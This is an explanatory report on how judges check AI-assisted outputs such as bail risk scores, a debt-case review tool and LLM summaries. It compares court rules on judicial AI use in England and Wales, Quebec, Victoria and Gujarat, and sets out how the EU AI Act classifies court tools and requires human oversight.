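# How judges check AI-assisted court decisions, and how they are trained to do it

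## What AI tools give judges and what checking them means

Judicial validation is a judge's own check of an AI output against the evidence and the law before relying on it in a ruling. Courts need such checks because they now use software as decision support, where a program informs a decision that a person still makes. American judges have for years used programs that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another offence. More recently, judges and court staff have also had programs that summarise case files, answer legal questions and draft orders. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), report an October 2025 survey of member states in which 46% of respondents reported generative AI in their courts, mostly for summaries and editorial help.

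Testing a tool is different from checking its output in a single case, although researchers often call both "validation". Testers run a program on many cases and count how often it is right. If it is right about 89 files in 100, a judge still has to find out whether the file on the desk is one of the other 11. But a judge who checks one file, however carefully, will not notice that the program makes more mistakes about one group of defendants than about another, because that pattern appears only in a count across many cases.

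### Four kinds of output

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to miss court or be rearrested, usually given as a number or a category. At a bail hearing, a judge might receive the label "high risk" for a 23-year-old who has missed two earlier court dates. It is hard to judge whether a single score is correct, because a person with a 10% risk can commit an offence without the estimate being wrong. Testers can instead check whether about 10 in every 100 people with that score go on to offend, a property statisticians call calibration. The judge can check immediately whether the recorded age and missed court dates are right, but it takes months or years to compare the estimate with an outcome. That comparison is impossible for people who stay in jail, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

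Some AI tools check whether a case file meets a specific legal requirement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the Default Assistant, which the researchers designed with judges and attorneys of the Los Angeles Superior Court. It covers lawsuits in which a company that has bought consumer debts asks for judgment because the defendant never responded. The program checks, among other things, whether the company has stated the date of the debtor's last payment. In the researchers' example, it displays the recommendation "Satisfied" and quotes a sentence from page 2 of the complaint that gives the date as December 4, 2022.

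Such a finding is correct if it matches what a careful reader of the whole file would conclude under the statute. A judge can confirm a quotation in seconds. Checking a finding of "Not Satisfied" takes more work, because the missing document could be anywhere in a file that averages about 55 pages. Making sure that no other page contradicts the quoted one also takes more work. Careful readers sometimes disagree, too. The law students who prepared the answer key for the Los Angeles study agreed on 88% to 100% of files, depending on the requirement, so the researchers used the majority view of three readers as the right answer.

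A research answer names the statutes and cases that bear on a question, such as how long a creditor has to sue. It is correct if the authorities exist, support the point, remain good law and include the decisions that go the other way. The judge can quickly look up a citation, but has to read the case to know whether it supports the point, and can find omitted authorities only by searching again. A one-page summary of a long witness statement is correct if it is faithful and keeps what matters to the dispute, which the judge can check only by reading the statement. CEPEJ therefore asks judges to verify that a summary matches the original. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising as a potentially useful task but does not recommend using AI for legal research.

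Draft text is finished prose for an order or judgment, such as a standard order extending a deadline or three paragraphs on why a claim fails. A correct draft gets the facts and the law right and states the judge's actual reasons for the decision. Names, dates and sums are quick to check, but the argument takes more work because the judge has to compare each step with the file. Whether the legal conclusion is right may become clear only years later, on appeal, and sometimes there is no agreed measure of correctness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, concentrates on risk scores partly because rearrest is much easier to measure than the legal correctness of an opinion.

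### How programs produce scores and text

The developers of a risk score usually start from records of past defendants whose later conduct they know. They look for recorded facts that go together with missed court dates or new arrests, and give each fact a weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the prediction as Ŷ = f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts and f for the rule that combines them. Most of the scores now in use rest on fairly old and simple statistics. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American tool for decisions on release before trial, has nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, which in general takes this form:

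log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a recorded fact and each b is its weight. The PSA's developers rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. COMPAS, a commercial product that courts in several American states have used, also seems to be close to a weighted sum, though its owner publishes little about how it works.

Someone must then decide where "high risk" begins. A lower cut-off puts the label on more people who would not have offended, while a higher one misses more people who do. Statistics cannot determine which mistake is worse. Judges need to know the cut-off because, if it is 35%, a person labelled "high risk" may well have a less than even chance of offending.

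A judge's own prediction draws on more than X. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add U, which stands for things a judge can see but the program has no data on, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε, which stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. A judge who checks a score might improve on it because of U or do worse because of ε.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on enormous quantities of writing to predict the next word or part of a word, and it generates text by repeating that prediction. On its own, it does not look up the law, so it can produce a hallucination, a plausible but false output such as a citation to a case that does not exist. CEPEJ distinguishes hallucinations that contradict the source text from those that add something false or impossible. A judge can find a contradiction by comparing the output with the case file, but must search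 legal sources to discover that a precedent was invented. CEPEJ regards hallucinations as inevitable, or at best reducible.

Even as models improve, it is still hard to guess where their errors are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI performance "jagged" because leading systems do well on some hard tasks and fail on simpler ones. A judge who reads a good analysis of a difficult point of law should not assume that its dates are right.

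Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves less room for invention. The program first fetches documents that bear on the question, and the LLM then answers from those documents. The Default Assistant works in this way:

1. Software converts the scanned filings into text and stores them page by page.
2. For each question, the program retrieves the four or ten pages closest in meaning.
3. The LLM picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
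4. A matching routine looks for each one in the original file and discards whatever it cannot find.
5. The LLM writes its recommendation and explanation from what remains.

A reader can thus be fairly confident that a quotation on the screen is in the file. But the program may have missed the decisive page, or the LLM may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a genuine quotation, and a judge has to check for both errors.

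### How people respond to the output

A program's recommendation is the output that points to a particular finding or outcome, and an override is a judge's decision that departs from it. Two known biases make overrides less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Satterthwaite (2025), the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, notes in her report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that this bias may make human input ineffective. Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. A judge who sees "8 out of 10" before opening the file may end up near 8 even after finding reasons to doubt it. Experiments with hypothetical cases have found anchoring among professional judges with no AI involved, so distrusting computers does not necessarily protect a judge from it.

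Whether it is good to agree with a program or override it depends on the case. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation on a point the person would have got right unaided, and appropriate reliance means accepting a correct one on a point they would have got wrong. Neither can be observed directly, because nobody can decide the same case afresh both with and without the program. Worledge and colleagues instead gave files to two groups of law students, showed only one group the program's output, and compared their answers. The students who saw the output caught most of the program's mistakes, and its correct recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt them.

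### Three separate questions about accuracy

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the tool is accurate, whether it is more accurate than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with the tool than without it.

If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that always predicts "no offence" is right more than 95% of the time, but it is useless because it identifies no one who will reoffend. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who offended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. A systematic review of six American pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which is better than chance but far from perfect.

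An AUC of 0.7 doesn't show whether judges predict better or worse than the tool. Judges' accuracy is hard to measure because they may jail someone partly as punishment, and because outcomes are known only for people who went free. Studies that try to deal with these problems disagree. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions and found that a machine-learning model could have reduced both crime and jailing compared with the judges' decisions. In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations were needlessly harsh and more error-prone than judges deciding alone.

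Suppose a tool does beat judges. It will still improve nothing if they ignore it, or if they override it where it is right and follow it where it is wrong. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time and made about as many errors as judges without it. The Los Angeles study measured all three accuracies on the same task, and the answers do not always line up:

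| Requirement | Program alone | Students without it | Students with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 87% | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 89% | 85% | 92% |
| Request matches the complaint | 93% | 90% | 91% |

On the payment date, students who used the program did as well as the program itself. On the match between request and complaint, the program was about three points better than unaided students, yet the students who used it hardly improved on average. But they caught 94% of the defective requests, up from 61% without the program, while wrongly rejecting slightly more of the sound ones. Whether this counts as better judging depends on how a court weighs granting an inflated judgment against rejecting a valid request. There were only 18 defective requests among the 204 reviews, so the size of the change is uncertain.

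On the debtor's address, students with the program did better than either students or the program alone, though Worledge and colleagues did not find the advantage over the program alone statistically significant. People and software may make different mistakes and correct each other, in which case even a tool less accurate than a judge could help. But the participants were new to the work and had a checklist and ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys average about four minutes.

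### Why the check falls to a human judge

Accuracy is one reason to require a human judge, but other reasons, including judicial independence, would remain even if the tools improved. Satterthwaite argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, which international human rights law guarantees, requires access to a human judge. Independence means that judges decide cases without improper influence. A government or company that designs and trains a court's software gains some influence over outcomes, and judges could face reprisals for departing from the software's recommendations.

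Judges also have a duty to give reasons. Satterthwaite raises UNESCO's concern that judges who accept AI outputs uncritically will stop explaining their decisions, except to justify disagreeing with the AI. A score of 8, for example, contains no legal reasoning that the losing party could ask a higher court to review.

The right to be heard is another reason for judges to know what went into an AI tool's output. A party can answer a witness or an argument, but can say little against a calculation whose workings are secret or that no one can explain. A judge who knows what went into the output can at least raise it with the parties and hear their objections.

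Finally, somebody has to answer for the ruling. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges in England and Wales that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents. CEPEJ likewise insists that AI outputs must never bind a judge, and legislators have begun to turn such demands into a legal duty of human oversight. If a judge signs a draft without reading it, the reasons in the ruling are not the judge's own, and the parties have not really had a hearing.

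Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks a human need not decide every case. He expects economic pressure to push routine decisions towards machines, at first only where the parties agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) calls it a "massively difficult question" whether a machine could ever be an independent tribunal under the European Convention on Human Rights. Vos would keep human judges for final appeals about basic rights and for developing the law. In other cases, he thinks people could give up a human decision if they give fully informed consent and legislation follows a careful public debate. He and Satterthwaite disagree over whether a human judge is part of the right to a fair tribunal or something a litigant may waive.

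## Court rules on what judges may use AI for and must check

A growing number of judiciaries publish rules on how their judges may use AI. The rules compared here, as they stood in October 2026, all require a human judge to make the decision and hold that judge responsible for the ruling. They differ on how much a program may do before the judge decides and what the judge has to read to check its output.

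### Which rules are binding

Gujarat, a state in western India, has the most clearly enforceable rules of the group. On April 4, 2026, its High Court released a policy, issued under its constitutional powers, that covers judicial officers, court staff, legal assistants and interns. Under the policy, whose text TaxGuru reprints, a judge cannot defend an error by blaming the AI tool. A breach counts as misconduct and can lead to disciplinary proceedings, according to *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026). The High Court of Kerala, in the south, had issued India's first such policy in July 2025. That policy bars district judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments and requires courts to record each use and how a person checked the output.

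The Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, also uses mandatory language in its two-page guidelines, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (May 14, 2026). Its judges, associate judges and judicial registrars "must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making", but the guidelines mention no sanction for those who do.

In Quebec, the chief judges of four levels of court signed joint guidelines on August 31, 2026. They had felt some urgency since March, when a newspaper reported that a decision cited cases that did not exist, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The chief judges call the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (guidelines on judges' use of generative AI) "recommendations". The guidelines list legal reasoning and the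 assessment of evidence among the uses that are "not recommended". A separate paragraph is stricter and states that judges must not use AI if the effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons. Quebec's rules are therefore among the strictest in the group, though the means of enforcing them are, at least on paper, among the weakest.

In England and Wales, two documents cover judges' use of AI. The guidance that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary updated in October 2025 applies to clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers as well as judges. Much of it is advice, but judges must check the accuracy of anything an AI tool supplies before they rely on it. The guidance names no penalty for a judge who fails to do so. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)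 followed on October 9, 2026. Its stated purpose is to guide the senior judges and officials who choose and introduce AI tools, and it sets out "expectations" for them. One passage, quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), applies to every judge. It requires that "Every AI output used in judicial work must be reviewed, verified and approved" by the judge responsible for the case.

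In July 2025, the Administrative Office of the US Courts, the federal judiciary's central agency, sent federal courts interim advisory guidance on AI. The agency's director described it that October in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The guidance allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools, but cautions them against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that they independently verify everything a tool generates. Individual courts can write their own local policies.

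State and federal judges can also use "Navigating AI in the Judiciary", published in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute. Legal Tech Monitor's *ABA Working Group Publishes Guidelines for Responsible AI Use* (2025) describes it as a set of recommended guidelines by five judges and a professor of law and computer science. eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026) reports that five of the six published a newer handbook in August 2026. No court has to follow either one, but a judge whose court has no policy may find little other guidance.

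### What judges may use AI for

The table compares the rules of England and Wales, Quebec, Victoria and Gujarat. "Advised against" marks a task that a judiciary does not recommend but does not forbid.

| Task | England and Wales | Quebec | Victoria | Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Silent | Allowed with checks, for the judge's own texts other than draft judgments | Silent | Allowed with checks |
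| Search for case law | Advised against, except as a reminder | Allowed with checks within a supplied document; open web search not included | Allowed | Allowed with checks |
| Search within the case file | Silent (pilots under way) | Allowed with checks, without confidential data | Allowed | Barred for sorting or filtering evidence |
| Summary | Allowed with checks | Allowed with checks, if purely descriptive | Allowed, but not in place of the evidence | Barred for testimony; otherwise allowed with checks |
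| Legal analysis | Advised against | Advised against | Silent | Allowed with checks in research; barred in applying the law to the case |
| Assessing evidence | Barred from displacing the judge's assessment | Barred | Barred as a substitute for fact-finding | Barred |
| Drafting reasons | Silent on wording; barred from displacing the judge's reasoning | Barred, except descriptive passages | Silent (proof-reading allowed) | Barred (language editing allowed) |
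| Deciding the outcome | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The judiciaries agree most on the uses at the bottom of the table and least on those in the middle, such as legal research. Victoria allows AI "as an aid to legal research" without further comment. The judiciary in England and Wales considers AI a poor way to find law that the judge does not already know, but accepts it for reminding judges of cases they would recognise. The difference may partly reflect the tools each judiciary had in mind. The English guidance describes public chatbots, which do not answer from authoritative legal databases, whereas Victorian judges may use only court-approved tools on case-related matters.

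Courts also disagree about whether judges may use AI to edit draft judgments. Judges in Gujarat may use it to improve a draft's language, and judges in Victoria may use it to proofread one. Quebec judges may use AI to correct and rephrase other text, but not draft judgments, for reasons of confidentiality. They should not give an AI tool their drafts, their notes on pending cases or legally protected information.

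That condition rules out much of what Quebec otherwise allows. For example, the guidelines allow AI to produce a purely descriptive summary of a witness's testimony, but a judge cannot put confidential or identifiable data into the tool. According to a self-assessment form in the annex, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. The courts also advise judges not to submit recordings or transcripts until someone has evaluated a tool for that purpose. The Superior Court has written an *Artificial intelligence governance framework* for a pilot project, but when the joint guidelines appeared, the four courts had no approved and secure generative tool in general use. Until they have one, judges will rarely be able to use AI to summarise testimony in a live case.

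England and Wales solves the same problem by allowing judges to use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have web access switched off. This fits poorly with the 2025 guidance, which still explains how to disable the chat history in a public chatbot. A judge who follows both documents might still use a public chatbot to help with a speech, but not for judicial work.

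The rules also differ in which programs they cover. Victoria's ban on AI in decision-making applies only to generative AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* had recommended banning any AI for judicial decision-making, with an exception for supportive uses. The court's narrower ban does not cover statistical risk scores, although a judge would still need the court's approval to use one in a case. Quebec's guidelines also cover only generative AI. Gujarat's policy explicitly covers risk assessment tools, and judges there may not use any AI when considering bail or sentence.

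Some of Gujarat's permissions and bans seem to conflict. One clause lets judges use AI to produce a structural outline for a judgment, provided that they fully review and rewrite it. The next clause absolutely prohibits AI in "judgment preparation", "notwithstanding any other provision". Read literally, the ban cancels the permission. Similarly, judges may use AI to extract the principle of a past case and to help interpret statutes, but not to "substantially influence" any finding of law. Yet a precedent that settles a case does substantially influence the finding. The High Court presumably means that judges may use a case found by AI after reading it and forming an independent view, but judges who face discipline for a breach might reasonably want this stated explicitly.

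### What a judge has to open, and who may do the checking

If a law clerk asks an AI tool for cases on late expert evidence and gives the judge a memo citing three of them, the required next steps depend on where the court sits.

In Gujarat, the clerk must tell the judge about the tool and its output. Somebody must then compare each citation and legal proposition with the full text of the original judgment, taken from an authoritative source such as the Supreme Court's website or a recognised law report. The policy warns that a correctly formatted citation is no evidence that the case exists. In some cases "a qualified human officer" may review an output instead of the judge, but whoever signs the resulting document is liable for its mistakes.

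In England and Wales, the same guidance binds the clerk and the judge, and the judge should discuss with staff how they use AI. The judge must check that the memo is accurate before relying on it, and should compare any legal material with a properly maintained legal source. The position statement adds a personal duty to review, verify and approve. Rose quotes no definition of these three verbs. On an ordinary reading, a judge could let a clerk look up the three cases but would have to personally verify the memo's claims before approving it.

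Quebec's guidelines are for judges and do not mention clerks, so the clerk in the example has no duty under them to check the cases or disclose using AI. The judge is still responsible for the accuracy of every authority in the ruling, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used", in CFJC Today's translation. If a clerk doesn't disclose using AI, the judge may not realise that the memo needs more care than usual.

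In Victoria, the clerk may use an approved tool, and the judge should have given clear directions about AI, including how much staff need to disclose. These rules can differ between chambers. Nothing in the guidelines expressly requires anyone to open the three cases, though a careful judge would look them up anyway, because judges remain personally responsible for their work. The court is more explicit with litigants and lawyers. In a speech that the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) published in May, its Chief Justice explained that they must verify their documents "with meaningful human control".

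Quebec has the most detailed rule about facts. A judge who uses AI output must independently verify all of it against the judge's own notes, the recording, the transcript, the source document or the original decision, as the case requires. A judge therefore can't verify a summary just by asking the same program whether it is sure, or by rereading the summary and finding it plausible, which vaguer texts could be read to allow.

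Translation is harder to check, because a judge who needs a translation usually cannot read the original. In Gujarat, a qualified translator or a judge competent in the language must verify the translation before anyone relies on it. Quebec permits AI translation only of texts the judge wrote, so the judge at least knows what the translation is supposed to mean. Neither Victoria nor England and Wales has a specific rule on translation, so a judge there who received a machine translation of a foreign contract would have to work out how to check it. The general English duty to check accuracy would be hard to meet without another person's help.

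Quebec's chief judges warn that the time spent checking AI output can cancel the apparent gain in efficiency. Victoria's Chief Justice reported that the court's own trials of AI led judges and staff to avoid tasks with a "substantial warranting burden", meaning tasks where vouching for the result takes a lot of work. They found AI more useful where the output did not have to be completely accurate, or where its form made checking easy. A list of page references is easy to check because the reader has to turn to each page anyway. A fluent five-page narrative of a trial without references is about the hardest kind of output to check.

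### Whether a summary already decides something

All of these judiciaries distinguish between assisting a judge and deciding for one. The distinction is clear enough when a program recommends rejecting a claim, but much less clear when it summarizes a document, because summarizing requires choosing what to leave out.

Checking each sentence of a summary against the original document does not reveal what the summary omits. For example, a witness might say on page 6 of a forty-page statement that she recognised the defendant, and mention on page 31 that the street light was broken. If a one-page summary includes the recognition but omits the broken light, every sentence in it is true, and a judge who checks it this way will find no error. But the judge may convict someone whom a reader of the whole statement would have acquitted.

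The usual reply is that the judge must still read the record. The guidance for England and Wales states this most plainly. It requires judges to read the underlying documents, without exception, and adds that AI cannot replace "direct judicial engagement with evidence". A judge who follows this rule will read about the light on page 31. A summary saves little time if the judge has to read everything anyway, but it can still save some. Victoria's Chief Justice described judges and staff using AI to navigate material they already knew and return to particular passages more quickly, without substituting the summary for the reading.

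The reply also depends on judges reading with an open mind after they have seen the summary. Someone who has just learned from it that the witness recognised the defendant may treat the broken light as a minor detail. This is the anchoring effect again, caused by a story instead of a number. Quebec's chief judges list anchoring among the risks that a judge should be able to recognise. Their self-assessment form includes a question on whether judges worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. A judge who answers no, or is unsure, should not use AI. This is the best protection against anchoring in any of these texts, but the form is optional and has no normative force.

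The body of the Quebec guidelines tries to distinguish two kinds of selection involved in summarizing. Descriptive selection means reporting who said or wrote what, and in what order, in a way that a reader can verify at the source. Normative selection means determining what is relevant, decisive or credible. A program may assist with descriptive selection, but only the judge may make normative selections.

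A summary probably cannot stay purely descriptive, because any text shorter than the original leaves something out. A program that drops the street light has in effect treated it as unimportant, even if it was told to describe without interpreting. The distinction between describing and interpreting works better for tasks in which the judge does the selecting. Quebec also allows a chronology built from facts that the judge has already identified, which the program only has to put in order. The judge also does the selecting when asking the program to find every mention of the street light in one document, although the program may still miss one. Judges can follow the guidelines more faithfully by telling the program what they are looking for instead of asking for "the key points".

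Gujarat forbids AI summaries of testimony altogether, along with the use of AI to sort or classify evidence or filter it for relevance. For other documents, anyone who relies on an AI summary must read the original before acting on it. The ban is easy to apply, and it covers the material where a missing detail is most likely to matter. But it also rules out harmless help, such as arranging 300 invoices by date. The Sedona paper, by contrast, counts searching and summarising depositions, which are records of testimony taken before trial, among the reasonable uses of generative AI, provided the judge verifies the result.

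Victoria's guidelines permit summaries, but not as a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence and arguments, or for fact-finding "when that is called for in judicial decision-making". The quoted words are ambiguous. If they qualify only fact-finding, the judge must always read or listen to the evidence. If they qualify the whole phrase, the judge may decide that a routine application does not call for a full reading and work from the summary instead. The Chief Justice repeated the sentence in his speech without settling the point. Under either interpretation, a judge who relied on the one-page summary at a criminal trial would breach the guidelines.

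Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful". Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes his defence that he took full personal responsibility for the text and used the program only for a task he was about to do himself and whose answer he already knew. That test would exclude a judge who asks a chatbot for the law on an unfamiliar subject and finds the answer convincing. It matches the English advice to use AI for material one would recognise as correct.

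Birss's defence would probably fail in Gujarat, where judges may not use AI to generate or substantially compose a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". Quebec would accept it only for a descriptive passage that the judge had fully verified and adopted, and not for any part of the analysis. The English approach relies on a competent judge being able to tell good reasoning from bad in text the judge did not write. The stricter courts seem to doubt this, or to believe that judges find out whether a decision is right by writing the reasons for it. A judge who starts to explain why a claim fails sometimes discovers that it succeeds, and is less likely to discover this when editing a finished explanation, even one that contains no mistakes.

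Outsiders can rarely tell whether a judge read the underlying documents or only an AI summary. The English guidance states that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a losing party must largely trust that the judge met the duty to read the documents. Kerala's requirement to record each use and each check would leave some evidence, but it would also add paperwork for courts that adopted AI to reduce it.

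### Vos and Birss on decisions by AI

The position statement limits AI to assistance. According to Legal Cheek, it forbids using AI tools to decide a case or to "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that the statement also forbids using AI to assess evidence. Birss issued the statement about a month before he was due to succeed Vos as head of civil justice. Vos had recently said that the public was likely to accept decisions made by AI eventually.

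The two positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. Vos made a prediction about public attitudes. His wider argument, that litigants could give up a human decision by informed consent, depends on legislation that does not exist. Birss's statement governs what judges and officials may do now, and the judiciary will keep it under review. Parliament could create an automated procedure for small claims without any judge breaking the rule. But nothing in the statement suggests that such a procedure would be welcome. It provides only for AI that will "support but not replace" judicial decision-making.

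Victoria's Chief Justice cited a 2025 survey by the National Center for State Courts, an American research body, which gives some evidence of public attitudes but does not test Vos's prediction directly. Of the people surveyed, 51% agreed that AI would hurt state courts by adding mistakes that judges and staff can't always catch and by making decisions harder to trust. Another 31% thought it would make courts more efficient, and 18% did not know. The Chief Justice expects Victorians to feel much the same. But the question concerned AI in courts generally, and the survey covered only one country in one year. People might object to AI in a murder trial but accept it for a disputed parking fine, particularly if they would otherwise wait a year for a judge.

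How much public acceptance matters depends on why a court wants human judges. The English position statement lists public confidence among its aims, along with judicial independence and the administration of justice. If confidence were the main reason to keep AI away from outcomes, the case for the rule would weaken as people got used to automated decisions. Quebec's chief judges, by contrast, declare that judging must remain a profoundly human act and that generative AI cannot perform it "even in part", in the press release announcing the Cour supérieure du Québec's guidelines, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). On that view, even widespread public trust in AI judges would not change the rule, because a program cannot bear moral responsibility for a ruling. Victoria's Chief Justice takes a similar position. He thinks that trust in courts depends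 on accountability, which he traces to a conscious human choice, and that courts would lose their reason for existing if judges used AI to make their decisions.

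## Laws on automated decision support in courts

Judiciaries' own rules apply to judges and their staff. Statutes and treaties can also bind the companies that sell AI tools and the ministries that buy them. The most detailed of these is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which resembles a product-safety law. It places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which in this field is usually the court. The heaviest duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

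### Which court tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of AI (European Union, 2024). Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to "a concrete set of facts". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets that wording. The Commission released the draft for comment on May 19, 2026, and it is not binding. According to a companion part, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

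The Commission reads point 8(a) as covering any tool that helps with either activity, even if the tool never recommends a decision. A court-appointed expert who uses AI for a report may be acting on the court's behalf, so the expert's tool can also be high-risk, but software for the parties' lawyers is not. A high-risk tool remains high-risk if a human reviewer is added, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the tool to do.

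That focus on intention leaves a gap. A general chatbot does not become high-risk when a judge privately asks it whether a witness is credible, because its developer did not intend it for courts. But a court that officially adopted the same chatbot to assess evidence might become its provider under Article 25 and take on all of a provider's duties.

Some tools escape the high-risk rules because they do not help with judging at all. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from published judgments. Other tools do fall within point 8(a) but can use an exemption in Article 6(3). It is available if the tool does one of four things:

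- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider decides whether its own tool qualifies. It must record its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database, and regulators can ask to see the assessment. The Commission's draft applies these provisions to many court tools, including the following:

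| Tool | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment from the case file | High-risk | Interprets facts and applies law |
| Selects precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk | Helps apply law to the case |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) | Records without analysing |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) | Organises without evaluating |
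| Sorts new claims by type of case | Exempt | Narrow procedural or preparatory task |
| Proofreads a judge's draft | Exempt | Improves completed work |
| Lists factual questions that a judge's draft appears to miss | Exempt, if it suggests no answers | Improves completed work |

The Commission's draft appears to treat chronologies too leniently. If two witnesses give different dates for a payment, a program that reconstructs the timeline has to show one date or both, and it also has to select which events to include. Unlike Quebec's guidelines, the draft does not require the judge to identify the facts first.

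No tool that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, for example by predicting behaviour. A bail score does that, so if it falls within point 8(a), its provider cannot argue that it is merely preparatory. Article 5 of the Act also bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It is less clear how the Act would treat a simple points table like the Public Safety Assessment, because a table with fixed weights may not count as an AI system.

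### A fact-finding tool and a hearing scheduler

A program like the Default Assistant, the Los Angeles tool that checks debt-collection files against legal requirements, would fall within point 8(a) if a European court used it. The program is intended for a court, and it goes beyond retrieval when it displays "Satisfied", because it has applied a legal requirement to the evidence. It need not help with the whole case, since the European Commission also counts help with a single element.

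The program would also fail all four conditions for the exemption. Deciding whether evidence meets a legal test is not a narrow procedural task. The program runs before the judge has finished the work, so it does not improve a completed result. It also does not look for patterns across past decisions. In the Commission's view, a program that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case cannot count as preparatory. The program is therefore high-risk, even if a judge rereads every page.

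The vendor could try to avoid this result by deleting the word "Satisfied" and showing only the relevant quotations. The Commission treats searching the evidence and giving references to it as outside point 8(a), but warns that a tool that labels material as more or less useful does more than a narrow procedural task. A program that shows a judge four pages out of 55 has to rank the pages, so it is hard to tell under the draft which description fits. The judge would depend on the program's selection almost as much as before.

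A program that sets hearing dates according to free courtrooms and judges' calendars is outside point 8(a), so it doesn't need the Article 6(3) exemption, and the duty of human oversight does not apply to it. The draft's closest example is software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays. The Commission considers that software ancillary, and the same reasoning applies to scheduling hearings.

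A scheduler could fall within point 8(a) if it began to assess the cases themselves. The Commission gives as examples software that determines whether a court has jurisdiction, whether a hearing should be public, or whether one judge or a panel should sit. A scheduler that gave earlier dates to detainees with apparently stronger claims for release would raise the same concern. One that only predicted which litigants would arrive late would profile them but would probably remain outside point 8(a), because the profiling rule removes the exemption for tools already covered by Annex III and does not extend the Annex to new ones.

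### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
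- stop the system safely.

For a tool like the Default Assistant, this might mean publishing its error rates for each requirement, linking every finding to the page it came from and letting the judge record a different finding without extra steps. The Act does not prescribe these features. Standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, but their work is late.

The article regulates what the provider builds and does not require a judge to open the file. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge could accept a wrong finding after a ten-second glance without the provider having broken the law. The duty to check the output before relying on it comes from other sources, such as a judiciary's own guidance or the ordinary duty to decide on the evidence.

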